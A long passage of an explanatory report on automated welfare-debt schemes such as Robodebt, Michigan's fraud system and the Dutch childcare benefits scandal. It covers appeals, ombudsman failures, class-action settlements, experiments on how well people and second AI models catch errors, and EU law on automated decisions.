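First-tier rulings do not bind other tribunal members, so an agency does not have to rewrite a national programme whenever one member disagrees with it. Another 114 decisions had favoured the department, but the Royal Commission found that they had not considered the law that might make averaging unlawful. If the department thought Carney was wrong, an appeal would have settled the question. Justice Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement in 2021, wrote that people could have avoided the hardship "had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions", or appealed them.

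In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to link this to his rulings. The following April he published his argument in a journal, where officials at the Department of Social Services read it. They asked an outside law firm for an opinion, and the firm advised in an August 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the draft but never had it finalised, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

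Agencies have continued since Robodebt to treat a ruling as applying only to the case it decided. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024 and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal outcomes. In many cases, they sent in documents without attending the hearing. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review debts affected by income apportionment using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal ruling in August had cast doubt on that reading.

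### Appeals that never began, and judges who agreed with the agency

Some of Michigan's claimants, such as Khadija Cole, learned of a fraud finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. Very few people appealed, and the agency resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 per cent of the total, through appeals. Its figures do not separate people who never saw a notice from people who ignored one or had no defence. But failure to appeal was a poor sign of guilt, because the agency withdrew 70 per cent of the unchallenged findings.

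Many Dutch parents did reach a judge, but the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule, and lower courts generally followed it.

The Council of State abandoned the rule in October 2019, ten years after the department had adopted it. In 2021 it published a review of its own role, concluding that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long, and its chairman apologised to the parents. The court had some excuse, since parliament had left a hardship clause out of the law. But it changed its interpretation in 2019 without a new law, so it could have done so earlier.

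The change corrected the rule for every later case, which no Australian tribunal member had the authority to do. The court's authority had also made its earlier mistake more harmful, because when a highest court misreads the law, each appeal confirms the error.

### Why reversal rates do not measure accuracy

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and receives 400 appeals, of which 240 succeed. The reversal rate is 60 per cent. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, two very different situations could lie behind this record:

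- 2,000 decisions are wrong. Of the people affected, 12 per cent appeal, compared with 2 per cent of those whose decisions are right.
- 6,000 decisions are wrong. People appeal at the same rate, 4 per cent, whether their decisions are right or wrong.

Both produce 240 successful appeals and 160 failures. In the first, 1,760 wrong decisions remain in force. In the second, 5,760 do.

In general, let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *b* the share of right decisions that they appeal. The reversal rate is then

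*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

This has the same form as the formula for the share of flags that are right. Calculating *e* from the reversal rate requires knowing how much more often people appeal when the agency is wrong than when it is right. A strong case encourages people to appeal, but a lost letter, an illness or a fear of officials can still stop them.

Reversal rates also depend on which decisions are included in the denominator. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a US Supreme Court case about disability benefits, the two sides gave reversal rates for the same programme ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent. The highest rate included only decisions that people had appealed after an internal review, while the lowest divided the reversals by a much larger number of decisions.

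An overall rate can also hide a problem in one part of an agency's work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reports that judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of its decisions on appeal in the year to September 2016. This figure covers appeals of every kind, so a manager could have learned almost nothing from it about the fraud software.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. The Australian tribunal rejected averaging in 79 per cent of the 545 cases that the Royal Commission counted. Some of the other 114 may have contained further evidence of steady pay, but it would be wrong to assume that all of those debts were sound. In the Netherlands, the tax department's string of court victories showed only that the judges read the law in the same way as the department, not that it was deciding cases correctly.

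To estimate its error rate, an agency needs to re-examine a random sample of all its decisions, including undisputed ones. The Dutch government did this when it checked whether it had correctly labelled families as acting with intent or gross negligence, years after it had used that label to refuse them affordable payment plans.

### How officials misled the Australian Ombudsman

An ombudsman or auditor can investigate without waiting for the right person to appeal. The Australian Ombudsman's office opened its own investigation in early 2017 and told the departments it would examine whether the scheme complied with legislation.

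On 16 January Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, and two colleagues met the investigators. The Attorney-General's Department's summary records that none of them mentioned the 2014 legal advice warning that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Social Services then asked a lawyer who had helped write that advice for a new opinion, which approved averaging as a last resort.

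In February the investigators asked for the legal basis of averaging, and Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 advice. But Human Services had separately given the investigators the 2015 brief to ministers, which mentioned the need for legislation, so they asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns.

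The head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, then wrote that his department was satisfied that the scheme met legal requirements. He did not know of the 2014 advice and had not checked. The Ombudsman's office gave his assurance substantial weight. Its April 2017 report criticised the letters and procedures, but both departments kept citing it to defend the scheme. Officials briefed a later minister, Michael Keenan, that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately.

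In March 2026, almost nine years after the report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because, as with Mark Withnell, the admissible evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Wilson's colleague Catherine Halbert, whom the Royal Commission had also found responsible for misleading the Ombudsman.

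The deception explains much of the failure, though probably not all of it. By March 2017 the investigators had two conflicting legal opinions and a brief that mentioned a need for legislation. They could have asked an outside lawyer which opinion was right, but they relied on the department whose advice was in question.

In 2019 the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a follow-up report with a section on whether the scheme was legal. Renée Leon, by then the head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might affect a case before the court. On 13 March he agreed to remove the section. Two weeks later government lawyers advised Leon that the recipient in that case had good prospects of winning. Leon did not tell Manthorpe, who published the report without the section.

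The Royal Commission recommended that agencies have a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers that the measures taken since then should prevent a repeat. Those measures should make concealment riskier, but investigators will still need to test what agencies tell them.

### The Dutch Ombudsman and Michigan's auditor

The Dutch Ombudsman was more successful at finding the problem. In the August 2017 report on the CAF 11 families, the Ombudsman examined the stopped payments, the unclear requests for evidence and the slow handling of objections, and called for compensation. But an ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, and most of the families waited until December 2019 for their money.

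The report still gave members of parliament and journalists an independent account to compare with the tax authority's. The Ombudsman had investigated how officials treated 232 families, so the report was less help to other parents harmed by the all-or-nothing rule, including those who had never used that childcare organisation.

Michigan's Auditor General reported in April 2016, eight months after the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had switched off automatic fraud decisions, so the audit came too late to prevent them. But auditors can choose which files and procedures to examine, so they can find faults that affect people who never appeal. The Michigan auditors criticised the agency's notices and the thin investigations behind them. Sixteen months later, the agency was still reviewing all its letters and had set up an investigations division.

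### The court cases that ended Robodebt

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, asked Australia's Federal Court to rule on her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. If a department withdraws a disputed debt, the court may have nothing left to decide, and the department can keep using the same method against other people.

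Deanna Amato filed a similar case on 6 June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling. But Masterton's claim had already led the government's lawyers to recommend asking the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, for advice. That advice arrived on 24 September. Another barrister then advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averages.

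Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared Amato's debt invalid because the information behind it could not support a conclusion that she owed the money. Carney had made the same point in a March 2017 ruling, which took 32 months to become government policy. The two court cases achieved the change in less than ten months.

The prospect of a public judgment was enough, without the court deciding a contested case, to make officials ask the Solicitor-General a question they had avoided. They could not easily ignore the Solicitor-General's answer. Even then, five weeks passed before Leon told the minister about the advice.

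### Cancelled debts, refunds and compensation

A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, began on the day the government announced the end of averaging. It led to two settlements. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the second, gives most of the amounts:

| Type of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | At least A$1,763 million |
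| Part that the government collected | About A$751 million |
| Part that it never collected | About A$1,012 million |
| Compensation, 2021 settlement | About A$112 million |
| Compensation, 2026 settlement | Up to A$475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs, 2026 settlement | Up to A$73.5 million |

The first three rows give a total and its two parts. In 2020 the government decided to cancel averaged debts and refund what it had collected on them. Returning people's own money and cancelling debts they should never have faced does not compensate them for the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia refers to a first settlement of A$1.8 billion, but only about A$112 million of that was new money for recipients, most of whom received small payments.

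The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to argue *misfeasance in public office*, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly exceeds their powers and knows, or recklessly ignores, that this is likely to harm someone. The attorney-general announced a new agreement in 2025. Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* described it as the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

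Beach, the judge, approved it on 23 June 2026 without holding a trial on misfeasance, so the approval does not establish that any official committed misfeasance. But Beach thought the case against officials grew stronger from 2017, when the problems were widely known.

Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who paid a debt based wholly on averaging, or who paid more than they owed. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that an averaged debt caused them loss. Claimants who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, as well as compensation for other losses. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after the death of someone close to them, if an averaged debt contributed to that death. It excludes people whose debts were based on income figures they supplied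 themselves.

One objector pointed out that people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor at the time, so they had no evidence of their illness. The court accepted some demand for proof because the fund is limited. The fixed payments reduce this difficulty, but people with very different losses receive the same amount.

In October 2026, Services Australia wrote in *New robodebt class action settlement* that fixed payments were expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that helped fund the case had gone to the appeals court over its payout. The court had awarded the company A$35 million.

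### Three lawsuits in Michigan

Michigan's claimants also needed several cases to obtain different remedies. *Zynda v. Arwood*, filed in federal court in April 2015, sought to change the agency's conduct. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions four months later, though its own staff had also raised concerns. A 2017 settlement required the agency to complete its review of the old findings. The review included cases that nobody had appealed, which made *Zynda* valuable to people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

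By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million it had taken based on findings that it later withdrew.

The claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* sued for damages in a state court in September 2015. The agency argued that they had sued too late because the time limit ran from its fraud notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the limit ran from the day the state took a person's money. In 2022 the court held that people could claim damages from the state for a breach of their right to due process, or fair procedure, under Michigan's constitution. The state then agreed to the $20 million settlement, seven years after the case began.

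In *Cahoo*, filed in 2017, the claimants sued individual managers and contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that their allegations, if true, described a breach of a clearly established right to notice and a hearing. The agency had already changed the system, so the case could not stop it. The claimants also had to prove what each defendant had personally done, which is harder than proving that a procedure was unfair. In 2023 the judges disagreed about part of the case.

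A Dutch case shows that courts can also examine a system before someone has lost an individual appeal. The system, SyRI, combined data on work, benefits and taxes to pick out people for fraud investigations, and the authorities used it only in neighbourhoods with many poor households. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes how a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it in February 2020 for violating the right to private life. The ruling ended SyRI but did not cover the tax authority's separate risk model for childcare benefit.

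### Does a right of appeal make verification unnecessary?

Checking every hit costs money, and many of the people flagged were overpaid. An agency could instead decide on the data it has and let anyone who disagrees appeal. People usually know if the decision about them is wrong, so appeals should direct staff to the cases that need attention. If an appeal succeeds, the agency can return the money.

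Suppose checking a debt with the employer costs $50, hearing an appeal costs $300, and the agency raises 100,000 debts. Checking them all costs $5 million. If 1 per cent are wrong and all 1,000 people affected appeal, hearing their appeals costs $300,000. The argument for relying on appeals is then a good one, at least if the debts are small and people can wait for a refund.

If 30 per cent of the debts are wrong and everyone affected appeals, the appeals cost $9 million, which is more than checking would have cost. If only a tenth of them appeal, the cost falls to $900,000, but 27,000 false debts remain. When errors are common, relying on appeals is less expensive than checking mainly because most people with false debts do not appeal.

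Michigan and Australia were much closer to this second situation. Even if all 4,955 Michigan appeals had succeeded, they would have accounted for only about a tenth of the fraud findings that the state later withdrew. The 431 Australian tribunal cases were about one for every 1,000 people with a debt under the scheme. The department itself reduced the debts of some other recipients, but usually only after those recipients had found their own payslips.

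Correcting decisions later was also expensive, and a refund cannot undo an eviction, a breakdown or a suicide. The 2026 Australian settlement allows up to A$60 million just to assess and pay claims, or up to A$480 for each of the 125,000 people who, SBS reports, had registered.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* is one of the best authorities for holding a full hearing only after an agency has acted. The Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because these decisions usually relied on medical reports. But under the procedure the Court approved, the agency first collected evidence about the person's condition, told them why it proposed to stop the benefit and let them answer in writing. The ruling therefore gives little support to an agency that acts on an unverified match and a letter that may not have arrived.

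Appeals are still necessary when decisions are verified. Under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, a family that had not paid its full childcare contribution lost its entire allowance. A call to the childcare provider would only have confirmed the missing payment, so the family needed someone with the power to overturn the rule.

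## How well people catch errors in automated recommendations

Agencies often have staff review software recommendations to catch mistakes before a decision is made, since an appeal can correct them only afterward. Researchers have tested such reviews by giving people advice that was sometimes wrong or unfair and recording how they responded. In one experiment, people avoided the error in about one in five cases where the suggestion was wrong. In another, they caught most of the mistakes.

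### Do people simply follow the computer?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in experiments with Dutch participants, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. In a second experiment, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, conducted with civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern.

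Dutch police officers were similarly selective when shown a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023, *‘Just like I thought’*). They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Such officers can correct a recommendation that looks wrong to them, but they will probably miss one that confirms a mistaken suspicion.

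In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 40 such policies. He concluded that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them.

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, each of whom chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

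About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither very closely. When the model graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still changed whom they favoured. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory model turned it into a preference for men. The fair model did not remove their bias on nationality.

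EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this, but it is weaker evidence about factual mistakes, such as a wrong employment date, because participants had no documents to check and nobody to call.

### Benefit caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested directly how well people catch factual mistakes. They gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules to 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits but do not decide claims. The 31 caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent right on average. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for every question. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance, and between 53 and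 100 per cent of those shown to each caseworker were correct.

The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96 per cent accurate got 76 per cent of the answers right, a gain of 27 percentage points. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised caseworkers' average accuracy by 8 percentage points.

Individual wrong suggestions did a lot of damage, however. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was as follows:

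| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy on these questions by 18 percentage points, from 38 per cent to about 20. The fall was largest on the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer correctly on their own. On the hard questions, nearly a third of caseworkers chose a wrong answer even when the chatbot had given them the right one.

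Caseworkers made both kinds of mistake partly because they could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly between good and bad ones.

*Helping the Helpers*, a report on the trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, puts the average gain in accuracy at 40 per cent relative to the caseworkers' accuracy without help, or about 20 percentage points. The benefit may be smaller in practice because use of the chatbot tended to decline.

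### Reviewers who had the documents

Review worked better in an experiment on debt collection cases. If a person sued by a creditor does not respond, the creditor can ask for a *default judgment*, a ruling in its favour without a contested hearing. The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each case, though a file averages 55 pages.

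Most of the people sued never respond, so the court's review is often their only protection. The researchers found that six of 92 randomly sampled requests had a defect that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt too old to enforce. The court had granted all 92. These field data cover staff reviewing creditors' requests, so they do not show how often officials override an algorithm. Six defective cases are too few to calculate a precise rate, but they suggest that a required review can become little more than approval.

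The researchers then gave 66 law students 12 cases each and up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone. The others used an assistant built on gpt-4.1, an OpenAI language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots). For each of seven legal requirements, the assistant recommended an answer and linked it to quotations or tables in the court file so the student could check it.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students working alone, a relative gain of 6 per cent, and about 26 per cent faster. They rejected nine of 11 fatally defective cases, compared with eight for unaided students, and caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had claimed too much, compared with 11. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

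### How many errors survive review

Suppose software flags *N* people, a share *w* of the flags is wrong, and reviewers stop a share *c* of the wrong ones. The share *c* is the reviewers' catch rate. Then

wrong decisions that survive = *N* × *w* × (1 − *c*).

If the software flags 10,000 people and 30 per cent of the flags are wrong, there are 3,000 errors to catch:

| Catch rate (illustrative) | Errors stopped | Wrong decisions that survive |
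|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 600 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 2,400 | 600 |

Some experiments have produced similar figures. When the chatbot was wrong, the Los Angeles caseworkers found the right answer about one time in five. The law students who used the assistant rejected 82 per cent of the fatally defective cases. Neither group was reviewing benefit debts, so an agency cannot assume its own staff will perform like either group.

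Reviewers also clear some people whom the software flagged correctly, and the model leaves this out. If they cleared 5 per cent of the 7,000 correct flags, the agency would lose 350 valid cases.

An agency cannot work out the catch rate from how often its staff override the software, although overrides are easy to count. In the example, staff who overrode 600 of the 10,000 flags would have an override rate of 6 per cent. If all 600 were wrong, the catch rate would be 20 per cent. If only 300 were, it would be 10 per cent, and staff would also have cleared 300 people by mistake. To measure the catch rate, the agency has to know which flags were wrong. It could thoroughly re-examine a random sample of flags, or add cases with known answers to the reviewers' ordinary work.

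### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers sometimes do not know why the software flagged someone, as was the case for the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit applications. Giving reviewers reasons does not always help, though. Explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in automated recommendations. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

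How well people catch errors seems to depend on the kind of explanation they get. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on incorrect advice, while explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce this reliance. Learning that an applicant's distance from a childcare provider raised the applicant's score helps a reviewer understand the software, but not determine whether the claim is wrong. A link to the page with the date of a debtor's last payment lets the reviewer check that date.

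In other cases reviewers have no new evidence. Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use search engines or other outside tools, so the caseworkers could compare a suggestion only with what they already knew. The law students could open the original files, which is probably one reason they did better, although the tasks differed in other ways. Without new evidence, even a careful reviewer may repeat the software's mistake. This may help explain why Michigan later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator.

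Lack of time also limits how many errors reviewers catch. Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", as Ben Green puts it (quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green*). In the Los Angeles study, trained research assistants needed about 14 minutes to apply the guidelines to a case, over three times as long as the court's staff had. Suppose an agency's reviewers can catch 80 per cent of errors when they examine a file properly, but have time to do this for only a quarter of the flags and approve the rest. They would then catch 20 per cent of errors overall and miss 2,400 of the 3,000.

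Reviewers may also find it harder to disagree with a recommendation than to accept it. Michigan's consultants, for example, wanted examiners to get a manager's approval before rejecting one. After the European experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of the professionals and held workshops with them. The participants saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer rules on when to override a recommendation and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right. Only 13 volunteers took part, and the experiment itself did not penalise anyone for disagreeing, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

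Finally, errors may be too rare to keep reviewers alert. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, someone who reviews 30 files a day will see about three errors a week. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people may put in less effort as AI becomes more accurate, so a better system could lead to worse decisions. In the caseworker experiment, by contrast, better chatbots led to more correct answers, although the gains levelled off once the chatbots were about 80 per cent accurate.

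A low catch rate also does less harm when there are few errors to catch. If only 3 per cent of the 10,000 flags were wrong and reviewers caught a fifth of those errors, 240 wrong decisions would survive, fewer than the 600 that excellent reviewers would miss if 30 per cent of the flags were wrong. But each wrongly flagged person would have a one in five chance of having the mistake caught, compared with four in five under the excellent reviewers.

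### When a second AI model checks the first

A second AI model is not subject to boredom and can review every file, but it is a useful check only if it tends to be right when the first model is wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models to find out how often they make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

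Models from the same company had more errors in common, but models from different companies also shared errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

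Newer models have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as

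*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. For these three models the result is about 1.4, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the second a share *p*₂, then both accept a share

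*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first part is what chance alone would produce, and the second comes from the correlation between their errors.

Suppose two models review the 3,000 wrong flags from the earlier example. Each misses 20 per cent of them, and the agency acts only on flags that both models accept. One model alone would leave 600 wrong decisions. Adding the second would reduce this to 120 if the models' errors were unrelated, but only to 360 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The second model is still worth having in this example, but it prevents only half as many wrong decisions as the agency would expect if it assumed the errors were unrelated.

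Choosing a second model from a different family may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, using simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

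Testing each model on a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors. If two models both label "the woman worked in May" and "the woman did not work in May" as true, each has made a mistake. The test misses shared errors that are consistent, such as when both models wrongly label the first statement as true and the second as false.

Some combinations of reviewers work better than others. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Song also had to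 exclude some records whose origin was uncertain.

Independent judges add little if they are wrong too often. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker, freely available models made rather different mistakes from the leading ones. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the estimated number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models from different companies.

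Models trained very differently can also fail on the same cases because they receive the same incomplete data, such as a tax record with only a yearly total.

### When AI is the better checker

A capable model that is not fully independent is still useful if it improves on the check an agency would otherwise have, which may be an employee with four minutes to read 55 pages.

In the Los Angeles experiment, the assistant on its own was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. For example, it was right about the date of the last payment and the time limit in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for the students. The students had a checklist and more than twice as much time per case as court staff, so they were probably more accurate than hurried employees would be, despite having less experience. The assistant also used gpt-4.1, a much older model than the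 GPT-5.6 Sol in Hossain and colleagues' test.

Students who used the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, usually by one to three percentage points. The researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant. If it is real, most of the improvement over unaided review came from the assistant, and the students added a little by correcting some of its mistakes.

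The assistant also showed little sign of bias in testing. When the researchers replaced defendants' names with names that people associate with different races and genders, its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Avoiding bias may be easier when a model has to find a date or an amount than when it has to judge a person.

AI does less well on questions that depend on professional judgement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that, in a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, language models could help trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. Gosciak and colleagues tested a chatbot built for caseworkers on 89 benefit questions, and its accuracy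 fell from 85 per cent with multiple-choice answers to 76 per cent when it had to write its own.

The Los Angeles assistant was also limited because it read only what the creditor had filed. It could detect a missing document or two amounts that disagreed. If every document had repeated the same false balance, neither the assistant nor a student with the same file would have found the error. Only the debtor, the original lender or another source could have supplied the information needed to find it.

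The strongest case for AI is therefore that it could help agencies collect such facts. Australia's compliance officers were able to investigate only a small fraction of the discrepancies each year. An AI system could write to employers, read the payslips they send back and compare the pay with what the person declared for each fortnight. The evidence would come from the employer, so it would be independent even if the same model had raised the original flag.

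Such a system could be less accurate than a trained officer and still prevent more mistakes. In the earlier example, officers who caught 80 per cent of errors but could examine only a quarter of the files left 2,400 wrong decisions. An AI system that caught 60 per cent but examined every file would leave 1,200. This assumes that employers reply and that the system does not treat a missing reply as confirmation of the debt.

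## What current law requires of human review in AI-assisted decisions

Reviewers need evidence to check an automated output against, but a law may only require that a person review each decision. Five questions help to show what a rule demands:

- Must the agency consult a different source from the one behind the automated output?
- Must it do so before the decision takes effect?
- Can the person see the data that the agency used?
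- Must the reviewer have the authority, reasons and time to reach a different result?
- Does anyone measure whether the review works?

The newer rules on automated decisions and AI apply more widely than the American matching Act of 1988 but say much less about evidence.

### The European rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Stopping a benefit has such an effect.

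Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises the decision must include its own suitable safeguards. Benefit agencies usually act under national legislation, so claimants' rights can differ between countries.

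Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its right to human intervention does not apply if an official takes a real part in the decision. An agency could therefore try to escape the rule by having a clerk approve each output. European regulators rejected this in 2018 guidance, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The guidance sets no minimum review time and does not require new evidence.

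In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which one organisation calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

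The court held that SCHUFA made an automated decision by producing the score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because only the lender would have had to explain the decision, and it could not explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it for it to apply.

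According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow the score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that reviewers are deferring to the score, because careful reviewers would agree with an accurate score most of the time.

It is unclear how the ruling would apply to the Dutch childcare risk model, where a high score led to a check and an official then made the decision. A court would have to determine how much the score influenced that decision, not just which files were checked. Even if the influence was strong, the agency could comply by giving the official a larger role, without requiring anyone to call the childcare provider.

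The GDPR is stronger on access to data. People can ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for solely automated decisions, for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that the explanation must describe how the organisation actually used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. But a right to request this information protects people less than a notice that sets out the data before the agency acts.

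The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. However, the Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees did more damage than many statistical models, but they would probably fall outside that definition.

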